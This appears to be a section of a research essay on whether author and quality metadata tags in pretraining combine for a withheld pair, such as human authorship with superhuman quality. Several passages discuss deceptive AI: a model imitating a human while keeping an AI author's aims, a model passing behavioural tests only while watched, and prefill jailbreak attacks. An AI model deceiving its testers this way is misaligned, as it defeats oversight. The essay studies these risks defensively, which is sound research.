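### A combination missing from the prompt

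*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models at many points during pretraining to see when they became able to combine two features. Each prompt describes a small invented language. In one example, "big trum" is *trum-or*, "many pab" is *pab-nak* and "big one zud" is *zud-or-um*. The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number, then asks for the fourth, "big many wug". The right answer is *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies the closest example writes *wug-or-um*, following "big" but ignoring "many", much as a model with tag neglect would. A program draws new words and endings for every prompt, so no model can have learned the answer beforehand.

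To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, the researchers used the margin

m = log p(correct answer) − log p(copied answer).

They stopped the model from attending either to the ending in the closest example or to the requested value, the word "many", and measured how far each change moved m. The difference is

D = average of [|change in m without the example's ending| − |change in m without the requested value|].

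D is positive when the example has more influence than the requested value, and negative when it has less. The table shows when OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints, reached each stage.

| Behaviour | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies the new word in 85% of answers | 11 billion |
| Gives the size ending correctly 70% of the time | 76 billion |
| Writes half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
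| Gives the number ending correctly 70% of the time | 338 billion |
| D turns negative | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | 1.5 to 1.8 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination in 15% of answers | 3.6 trillion |

The model could handle each ending long before it could combine them. Even after 3.9 trillion tokens, it ranked the right form first among the four possible on 53 percent of prompts and wrote it on only 17 percent.

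Activation patching replaces information instead of blocking it. The researchers ran a second prompt that asked for the other number, copied the model's internal representation of that word into the original run, and let the remaining layers continue. They counted a success only if the model then wrote the complete form for the new value. When the prompt had already shown that form, the Pythia models, an older open family, succeeded 59 to 69 percent of the time. When it had not, they succeeded at most 8 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for OLMo-2-7B and 91 percent for Qwen3-8B. The Pythia models had encoded the requested value but could use it only to choose among forms already in the prompt. An author tag could have the same limited effect, changing which familiar kind of text a model writes without enabling it to write a new kind.

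Size did not explain the differences among the 17 models in the main comparison. Pythia-12B ranked the copied answer higher, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B ranked the correct one higher. In the MAPLE experiments, however, larger models switched their answers by location more often. Long training was not enough either, since OLMoE-1B-7B still ranked the missing combination first less often than chance after 5 trillion tokens.

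### What a short run can miss

Each run in the 24-cell design described earlier uses 12 billion tokens. After that many tokens, OLMo-2-7B could copy a new word but do little else in this test. If a model ignored the author tag on a withheld pair after the same amount of training, it might still learn to use the tag with a hundred times as much text.

These figures don't transfer directly to tags, because the combination is missing from the prompt, not from pretraining. The model has to learn four new endings from a few lines and use them at once, whereas a control token keeps its meaning across millions of documents. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the missing form is impossible, but a corpus with no superhuman documents by human authors gives a model some reason to doubt that such documents exist.

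Two results suggest that models can learn to compose much sooner. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B passed the last two thresholds in the table at about 140 billion tokens. They also continued training a partly trained SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters, replacing 3 percent of the text with documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, its preference for copying had almost vanished and it wrote the missing form on 56 percent of prompts, with almost no change in its loss on ordinary text. In a smaller model, documents that showed every requested combination on another word worked as well as documents that left one out. Practice with combinations that are present may therefore be enough, which is encouraging for withheld pairs. But when the researchers trained five larger models similarly, the benefit generally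 did not extend to other composition tasks.

A model can also come to follow the requested value less as it trains. In the translation models of Gu and colleagues, the target-language token lost influence because the source language already predicted the output language. The invented languages don't allow this, because every prompt assigns new endings. A corpus in which all superhuman documents have AI authors is closer to the translation case.

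An experimenter with a small budget could use the blocking test. The model would score a genuine human answer and a genuine AI answer from the withheld quality level, once normally and once without access to the author tag. If the tag's effect on the difference between the two answers' scores grew from checkpoint to checkpoint, a longer run might succeed even though the short one had failed. In all seven pretraining runs that ended above chance, the requested value had come to have more influence than the example by the time accuracy crossed chance, although in one run the balance was still fluctuating. This order did not hold in direct fine-tuning on the task, so the early signal may not appear in every kind of training.

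### Tags in a large released model

*Step 3.5 Flash* has 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for each token, so it is far larger than the tagged models in the controlled studies. Its developers put the tags before each training text x in a readable string M, with values such as "Paper" for the content type and "EN" for the language. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of pretraining, the model learned to predict both parts:

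−log P(M, x) = −log P(M) − log P(x | M).

After that, the developers dropped the first term and kept the tags as input.

The dropped term matters for unseen pairs because it trains the model on which tags occur together. M comes before the text, so the model must predict later tags from earlier ones, such as the domain and source from the content type and language. While the term is in the loss, it directly rewards a low probability for combinations that the corpus lacks. Masking the tags removes that reward, but the model may keep what it has already learned. An experimenter who doesn't want to teach a model that a withheld pair does not exist could mask the tags from the beginning.

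In their appendix on the tags, the developers explain the change with the hypothesis that the model had already learned to use the tags. The appendix includes no comparison with an untagged run, no test of what happens when a user changes a tag, and no score for unusual combinations. The model's strong benchmark results show that a developer can train a capable model with tags at this scale, but not how much the tags contributed.

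The developers also used six classifiers to sort web pages into five quality tiers, and they discarded the lowest two in the final recipe. The tag fields they list do not include quality, date or author. Tagging each page's quality tier would have let them study quality together with source in a model of this size, with little extra work.

### How models treat future dates

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, even when the text gave no obvious clue to the year. The pattern was irregular, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted reports of a midterm election victory in years without midterms and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues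 concluded only weakly that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They also removed an earlier example in which a future date seemed to improve the output, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

More recently, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to test which year models treat as current in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked models directly what year it was, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. For the second method, they took the current year to be the first one for which present and future verbs together were more likely than past ones. In 13 models without later fine-tuning, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

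The researchers then added a sentence stating the current year to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the prompted year.

| Model | Stated year | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
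| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The OLMo2 model's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, so its failures under the strict exact-match test were not simply misses by a year or two. Editing the network's weights directly could change either measure, but an edit that changed one left the other nearly unchanged.

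A user who requests a document from 2040 could therefore get one that states the right year but otherwise reads as if written in 2024. A date tag present throughout pretraining might work better than a system prompt, because a document tagged 2015 would normally discuss 2020 in the future tense, which would link the tag to verb tense. Tense is also an easy test for the 24-cell design. After training without human answers from 2026, the experimenter could set both tags to that combination and check whether the text switches from past to present tense at 2026.

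It is often unclear which dates fall after a released model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with the models' own claims and with estimates from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the tests found changes at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that data collected later from users can still reveal a little about subsequent events. The safest dates to test are those after the model's release, provided that nobody has since updated its system prompt.

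### Recognising an author and writing as one

Hubinger and colleagues also reported a case in which a model seemed to infer an AI author. Text-davinci-002 wrote a short, bland article under the title "The future of AI". When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the title, it continued with "Sophia". The model may have recognised its own text as machine-written, or it may have learned that such a line at the end of an article is typical of AI authors. They noted that its instruction training could have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also got different text when they repeated the test later.

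Current models recognise AI writing far more reliably. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 was 94 percent accurate about who wrote the prose and 97 percent accurate about who supplied the ideas. For human prose based on AI ideas, it identified the source of the ideas in 98 percent of cases, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30 percent. Even leading models therefore vary widely in their ability to separate ideas from wording, which an authorship test requires.

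The same experiments tested whether dates influence these judgements. Replacing every year in 190 documents with 2026 changed at most four verdicts on either question for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 29 of its verdicts about the ideas to "AI". Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before language models existed. When it made this argument about AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3 to 35.4 percent. Hubinger and colleagues describe this kind of inference from date to author in their chess example.

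The models' explanations hint at how they would attribute excellent work. The explanations list hedged claims as signs of AI prose, stated morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. So on ordinary documents, at least one mark of quality counts as evidence of a human author. That could reverse for work beyond human ability, but the test documents were texts such as essays, reviews, news and fiction, so they provide little evidence of how a model would attribute a superhuman proof.

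Recognising an author is also different from writing as one. A model with perfectly consistent probabilities could use Bayes' rule to turn one ability into the other, but real models need not be consistent. To test the connection, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. Among accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had identified from real comments, it named the intended user for at least one imitation in 45 percent of cases. The figure was 4 percent for familiar accounts that it had failed to identify from real comments, and zero for unfamiliar accounts that it had not identified.

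So the ability to imitate a writer went along with the ability to recognise their real work, and both depended on familiarity. No model can be familiar in this way with humans who write superhuman work. It would have to build their style from other humans' writing and from other excellent work, which the Reddit test did not require. The same model also wrote and judged the imitations, so they may contain cues that human readers would not accept as the user's style.

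### When the training corpus is unknown

If a tester asks a released model for a superhuman proof by a human and the result reads like AI work, the tester can't tell why from the output alone. The model may never have read such a proof, or it may have read many AI proofs with human names on them. Instruction training may also have given it an assistant's style that no label fully removes. A convincing human style would be just as hard to interpret, because the model might be adapting a similar human proof from its training data.

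AI text is now common enough to make the problem serious. *Frontier models need only one text* cites an estimate that AI wrote 31.1 percent of the text on quality-filtered web pages from August 2026. Much of that text probably carries a person's name or no author, so a corpus may contain many examples of a combination even when the developer's tags show none.

Indirect measures of what a model was trained on are only partly informative. For the peer reviews in the same experiments, the researchers counted how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open training corpus. This count correlated at 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 identified that reviewer's work. Asking a model how familiar it was with a person predicted its success better than the other measures they tried. But familiarity with a person concerns a single tag value, and training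 data can cover an author and a subject well without including that author's writing on that subject.

An open corpus allows a more direct check. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2020 there was" in samples of OLMo2's training data and found that the counts closely matched the model's choice of tense. If documents were labelled for authorship and quality, a researcher could also count how often human authorship occurs with a given level of quality. But a rare pair usually differs from common pairs in subject, difficulty and date as well, so if the model handled it badly, the researcher couldn't tell from the counts whether its rarity or one of those other differences was responsible.

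## What a held-out test can establish about a frontier predictor

An experiment with a withheld pair avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses which pair is missing and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If the resulting model's writing differs from the full-coverage model's by more than repeated runs differ from each other, the missing documents are the likely cause.

A held-out test can also refute the general claim that tags which work separately also work together. Anyone who sets two tags that never occurred together in training is assuming this. One combination that clearly fails over several runs is enough to disprove it.

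The experiment can also measure how the result changes with coverage. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, image models drew the right shape more often in withheld colour and shape combinations as coverage rose, and at 75 percent coverage they got both properties right for every withheld combination. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a similar result in language pretraining after withholding 4,644 of 23,220 pairs of countries from a comparison task. Late in training, the values being compared predicted the model's answers about as well for the withheld pairs as for the others. But that many pairs implies 216 countries, so each country still had about 170 partners in training, while the superhuman tag has only one partner, the AI author.

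### From a small model to a frontier model

These findings describe the models in the experiment. An argument from one of them to a frontier model, asked for superhuman work by a human, needs six premises:

1. Each tag works on its own, and the withheld text did not reach the model in another form.
2. The missing pair caused the result.
3. Human authorship and superhuman quality combine in the same way as the tags in the experiment.
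4. Models treat a gap that an experimenter made like a gap that exists because nobody has done such work.
5. The measurements show what kind of author the model predicts, as well as the style it writes in.
6. The model's way of combining tags survives more parameters, more data and post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

The experimenter can check the first two directly, with tests of single tags, a search for leaked text and a full-coverage run.

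Different pairs of tags probably do not behave alike. Camposampiero and colleagues found that some pairs of image attributes were much harder than others. Almost no type of network could handle new combinations of shape and size on any dataset that included both. A test should therefore use several pairs, including some that, like authorship and quality, combine a tag for a text's origin with a tag for its merit.

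Results also depend on the kind of model. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* found that image generators that predicted discrete tokens handled withheld combinations better when they were also trained with a continuous objective. Language models predict discrete tokens, so results from continuous image models may overstate how well language models handle withheld combinations.

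The last three premises are harder to check, and most of the objections below concern them. If a reader considers each of the last four premises 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

### A pass and a failure support different conclusions

A model passes if its output for the withheld pair matches that of the full-coverage run. A pass shows that a network can learn to combine the two tags without an example of the pair, and it gives a developer a training method worth trying at a larger scale. The developer also needs the last four premises to be true to rely on the human tag in a frontier model.

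A failure supports a more limited conclusion but requires fewer assumptions. It shows that this training method does not guarantee the right behaviour, so a developer who wants to rely on the tag needs other evidence. A frontier model might still behave correctly, since models may learn to combine features only late in training.

Either result is weaker evidence if it would often occur even when the frontier model behaves the other way. Suppose a frontier model is equally likely to combine the tags correctly or not, and the small model passes 60 percent of the time if the frontier model will succeed and 30 percent of the time if it won't. A pass then raises the probability of success at the frontier from 50 to 67 percent, and a failure lowers it to 36 percent. A 67 percent chance is a reason to continue the research, but it is far too low to rely on the tags if failure means reading the work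 of a manipulative AI under a human label.

### When the gap reflects the world

In the 24-cell design, the training corpus contains no high-quality human answers, but nothing in it suggests that people can't write them. A frontier model's corpus includes reports that chess engines beat every grandmaster and that AI systems prove theorems people could not, so the model may have learned why no human work has the superhuman tag. It might correctly fill a gap like the one in the 24-cell design and still attribute superhuman work to an AI.

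Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a developer could make an unlikely request seem more plausible by deleting the training text that contradicts it. But they see a related difficulty, because this works only if the model doesn't start predicting the developer's filter instead of the world.

Plausibility appears to affect what a model accepts from its training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that asserted false facts. Some facts were believable, such as a golfer's decision to reject a new league, and others were absurd, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. On most measures, the probability the model gave each false answer before fine-tuning explained about 60 percent of the variation in how successfully the facts were implanted. A model might resist an implausible pair of tags for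 the same reason, although the study tested only false facts.

An experimenter can answer this objection by varying how plausible the withheld pair is. Several runs would withhold the same pair but include different background articles. The articles would describe excellent work by the author type in the first corpus, not mention such work in the second, and explain that these authors never produce it in the third. The author types should be artificial, because a model may already know too much about real ones. If the model followed the author tag 90 percent of the time after training on the first corpus and 40 percent after training on the third, the 90 percent would give little reason to expect it to follow a human author tag on superhuman work. The third corpus can't have a full-coverage run, because the added documents would contradict the articles.

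Hubinger and colleagues suggest similar tests with prompts. One test tells a model about increasingly unlikely situations, from a fall in chip production to all AI systems having melted, to see how its predictions change. Another alters an electromagnetism textbook so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, the original textbook or correct seven-dimensional physics. The equivalent test for tags would raise the requested quality step by step to find where the human tag stops working.

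These tests answer the objection only for the range of plausibility they cover, and superhuman work by a human may be less plausible than any pair an experimenter can construct.

### Tags the model may not believe

A model can also fail because it predicts well. If it infers, as in the earlier calculation, that a superhuman text tagged as human is probably mislabelled, it will write like an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this problem. They advise developers to commit in advance to keeping all training metadata as genuine as they can, and to give the model as much evidence of this as possible, so that it never predicts deliberate mislabelling. They think a user can still set false metadata in testing or in use, as long as none appears in training. They reason that the model should ideally learn to predict only the process that collected its training data, and a user's prompt is not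 part of that process.

This permission is essential for unseen pairs, because a request for superhuman work written by a human combines tags that no real document has together. But the permission depends on what the model has learned to predict. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model might learn to predict any stream of data that resembles its training data, including prompts. False tags in prompts could then be a problem even if every training tag was correct.

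Models seem to learn how far to trust a tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often their two tags correctly indicated whether a definition was accurate. The model treated the tags alike when they were uninformative, and more differently as they became more reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains this as the model inferring from its training data how reliable each source is.

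A source's reputation seems to matter less than its record. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the model accepted the false facts about equally in each case. If acceptance depends mainly on a source's record, a notice in the corpus that all tags are accurate will achieve little. The tags would have to agree with the text in very many documents, and a developer could help by leaving the author tag off any document whose authorship is doubtful.

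An experimenter can test whether a model treats its tags as unreliable by deliberately introducing errors. Separate runs would swap 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the author tags, but only on low- and middle-quality documents, so that the withheld cell stays empty. Errors weaken the author tag's effect everywhere, so the experimenter would compare the change in output for the withheld pair with the change in the remaining human cells. If output for the withheld pair becomes more AI-like by a larger amount, the model is probably treating the tag as unreliable, not just making less use of it.

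### Human style and human authorship

A model could write convincingly human prose while taking the ideas, and perhaps the aims, from its prediction of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in fine-tuning. Training a model to be helpful might make it predict either a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both earn the same reward. Likewise, the human tag might make a model predict either a human or an AI imitating one.

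Slocum and colleagues faced a comparable problem, because a model can repeat a false fact without using it elsewhere. They measured whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements. The results sometimes differed between measures. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A carefully written system prompt also made a model use false facts in its work, but the model often abandoned them in a debate.

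Training can change a model's answers far more than its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and then asked them about the facts directly. The models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

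For authorship, an experimenter can adapt these measures:

- **Consequences.** Human and AI authors differ in more than phrasing, for example in the mistakes they make and the length of the calculations they attempt. The experimenter lists such features in advance and compares the output with genuine text from the withheld cell.
- **Pressure.** The experimenter inserts a paragraph of AI-like prose halfway through a document, or asks for an account of how the author found the result, and checks whether the rest still fits a human author.
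- **Internal activity.** A probe learns to distinguish human from AI authors on documents without tags, then classifies the model's activity as it writes under the withheld pair. If the probe's training documents had tags, it could simply learn to detect the tag.
- **A planted aim.** The AI documents in the corpus recommend a fictional software library whenever the subject allows, in different words each time, and the human documents never do. If high-quality answers under the human tag still recommend the library, the tag has changed the prose but left the AI author's aim in place.

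The planted aim is harmless, easy to count, and the closest to the danger that worries Hubinger and colleagues. But a model could learn to leave out the library as one more habit of human text, without any general change in the author it predicts. Planting several different aims, and keeping some out of the experimenter's own tuning, would make that less likely.

Internal measures can be hard to interpret too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept statements inside a facts tag. For false statements inside the tag, an internal signal of falsity averaged 1.46 before training and at most 0.01 afterwards. Outside the tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The tag clearly affected more than the wording of the replies, but the models may have come to treat the statements as true, or training may only have suppressed the signal that marks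 them as false.

### Whether a pass will last

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that success on held-out evaluations reliably predicts later behaviour. They were writing about signs that a model has goals of its own, such as how it responds to the prospect of a shutdown, not about tags. A developer could train a model to give the right answers on some tests for these signs, then evaluate it on the rest. The researchers thought this might be worth doing, but were sceptical that even a perfect score would last if the model's underlying bias favoured the opposite behaviour.

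The same doubt applies if a developer adjusts the training until every withheld pair passes. If 20 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the failure rate among pairs chosen in the same way is below about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound doesn't apply to the pair of human authorship and superhuman quality, which isn't chosen at random. It is of interest because superhuman quality is strong evidence against a human author, which might also bias a model against following the human tag.

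A model can also pass a held-out test at one point in training and fail the same test later. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models worked sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. OLMo3-32B got 81 percent of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores stayed steady throughout. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings on such tests but did not remove them.

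The experimenter can best answer this objection by measuring the bias. They first train without any remedies and count how many runs pass. For each run that fails, they return documents to the withheld cell until the model passes, and record how many it took. If, say, nine out of ten runs pass without remedies and still pass at later checkpoints, the bias probably favours combining the tags. If a pass requires several remedies and a lucky choice of checkpoint, the bias probably works against it, and the final score deserves little trust. The withheld pairs should include some whose tags are strongly correlated in the rest of the corpus, since random pairs are too easy.

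Hubinger and colleagues point out a limit of all behavioural tests that also applies to this reply. A deceptive model could behave as required whenever it might be under test. A small pretrained model is very unlikely to do this, so testing one can't show whether a much more capable model would.

### What a trend over sizes can show

Suppose models with 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters follow both tags in 40, 55, 70 and 82 percent of cases. The log-odds rise by about 1.3 for every tenfold increase in size. A straight line through these points predicts 90 percent at 10 billion parameters and 99 percent at a trillion.

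The first prediction is reasonable, and the experimenter can check it by training one more model. The second extends the line more than 300 times beyond the largest model. Larger models may be better at combining tags, but also better at inferring that a superhuman text with a human tag is mislabelled. Results could therefore improve up to some size and then get worse, and the four measured points fit that pattern just as well.

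Experiments on other tasks give mixed evidence about scale. Wen and colleagues found that larger models generalised more steadily on easier tests but showed the same sudden swings on harder ones. Yang and colleagues examined sixteen series of released checkpoints. Only four clearly ended above chance at supplying a missing combination, and one of those was from a model with just 3 billion parameters. *ConTSG-Bench* (2026), which tests models that generate time series, found that the models that followed their conditions most faithfully were also more sensitive to new combinations. Even if individual tags work better in larger models, combinations of them may not.

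Training settings can change the result even when model size is fixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that trust in reliable tags weakened as they increased the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) and effectively vanished at the largest batch size. A fair comparison of model sizes therefore has to keep the rest of the training method as constant as possible, and a frontier developer is unlikely to use the same method.

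A rising trend is a reason to fund the next larger test, but a falling one would suggest that the problem gets worse as models improve, which is a stronger reason for caution.

### What post-training may change

Most people use frontier models after post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether the resulting model is still a predictor, restricted to text that earns a high reward, or has become an agent that pursues reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain that the model is still a predictor. If it has become an agent, neither their methods for steering a predictor nor a test of how a predictor combines tags offers any assurance.

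They cite a mathematical result that supports the first possibility in one case. If training penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained distribution p, the ideal outcome is

π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Even in this favourable case, post-training can undo a tag's effect. Suppose that half of a pretrained model's output for the withheld pair is human-like and half is AI-like, and that graders give the AI-like half one extra point. With β at 0.5, post-training multiplies the odds of AI-like text by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its share from 50 to 88 percent.

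Reinforcement learning may not supply a combination that pretraining lacked either. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had never seen one of two sets of symbols in pretraining scored zero on tasks written with that set, even after reinforcement learning. When pretraining included some of those symbols, reinforcement learning became effective, but the gains did not carry over to problems that mixed the two sets.

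The effect of post-training can also depend on which checkpoint it starts from. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of one model on insecure computer code, and some became more likely to make harmful choices while others became slightly safer. They also gave two checkpoints the same general post-training and tested them with attacks that write the start of a harmful reply for the model. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53 percent of the attacks, and the one taken after 4.9 trillion resisted 21 percent.

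An experimenter can study this at small scale by post-training the models from the withheld-pair experiment, starting from several checkpoints, and repeating every measurement. The experimenter can also check how post-training changes the metadata a model predicts for a given text, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. If a model recognised human authors before post-training but attributes everything to an AI afterwards, a test of the pretrained model no longer describes the model people use.

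### Possible results and next steps

If one tag overrides the other, the way they were learned may be the cause. *MOSAIC* (2026), which uses control tokens for safety rules, reports that tokens trained separately can dominate each other when a user combines them. Its remedy is to train on many combinations. Because K tokens can form 2^K − 1 sets, the method divides the training budget equally among set sizes rather than among individual sets. An experimenter could do the same with authorship, quality and other tags while still withholding the pair of interest.

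The table assumes that each tag works on its own and that the full-coverage run succeeds.

| Result for the withheld pair | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive:** both tags have their usual effect | This network can combine these tags without an example of the pair | Whether genuine work follows the additive rule, and whether the result holds for implausible pairs | Compare with genuine text, then make the pair less plausible |
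| **Author tag wins:** ordinary human work | The human tag keeps its effect, at the cost of quality | Whether the model lacks the skill or does not attribute it to humans | Request the same quality from an AI author, then train on more tag combinations |
| **Quality tag wins:** AI-like work under a human label | The human tag is not a safeguard for this pair | Whether the model neglects the tag or infers that it is wrong | Vary the error rate of the author tags, and look for a planted aim |
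| **Incoherent text** | The model has no usable rule for this pair | Whether longer training would produce one | Test later checkpoints and larger models |
| **Varies with plausibility** | The model uses what it knows about the world to interpret the tags | Where superhuman work by a human falls on the scale | Add less plausible pairs, and repeat at several model sizes |
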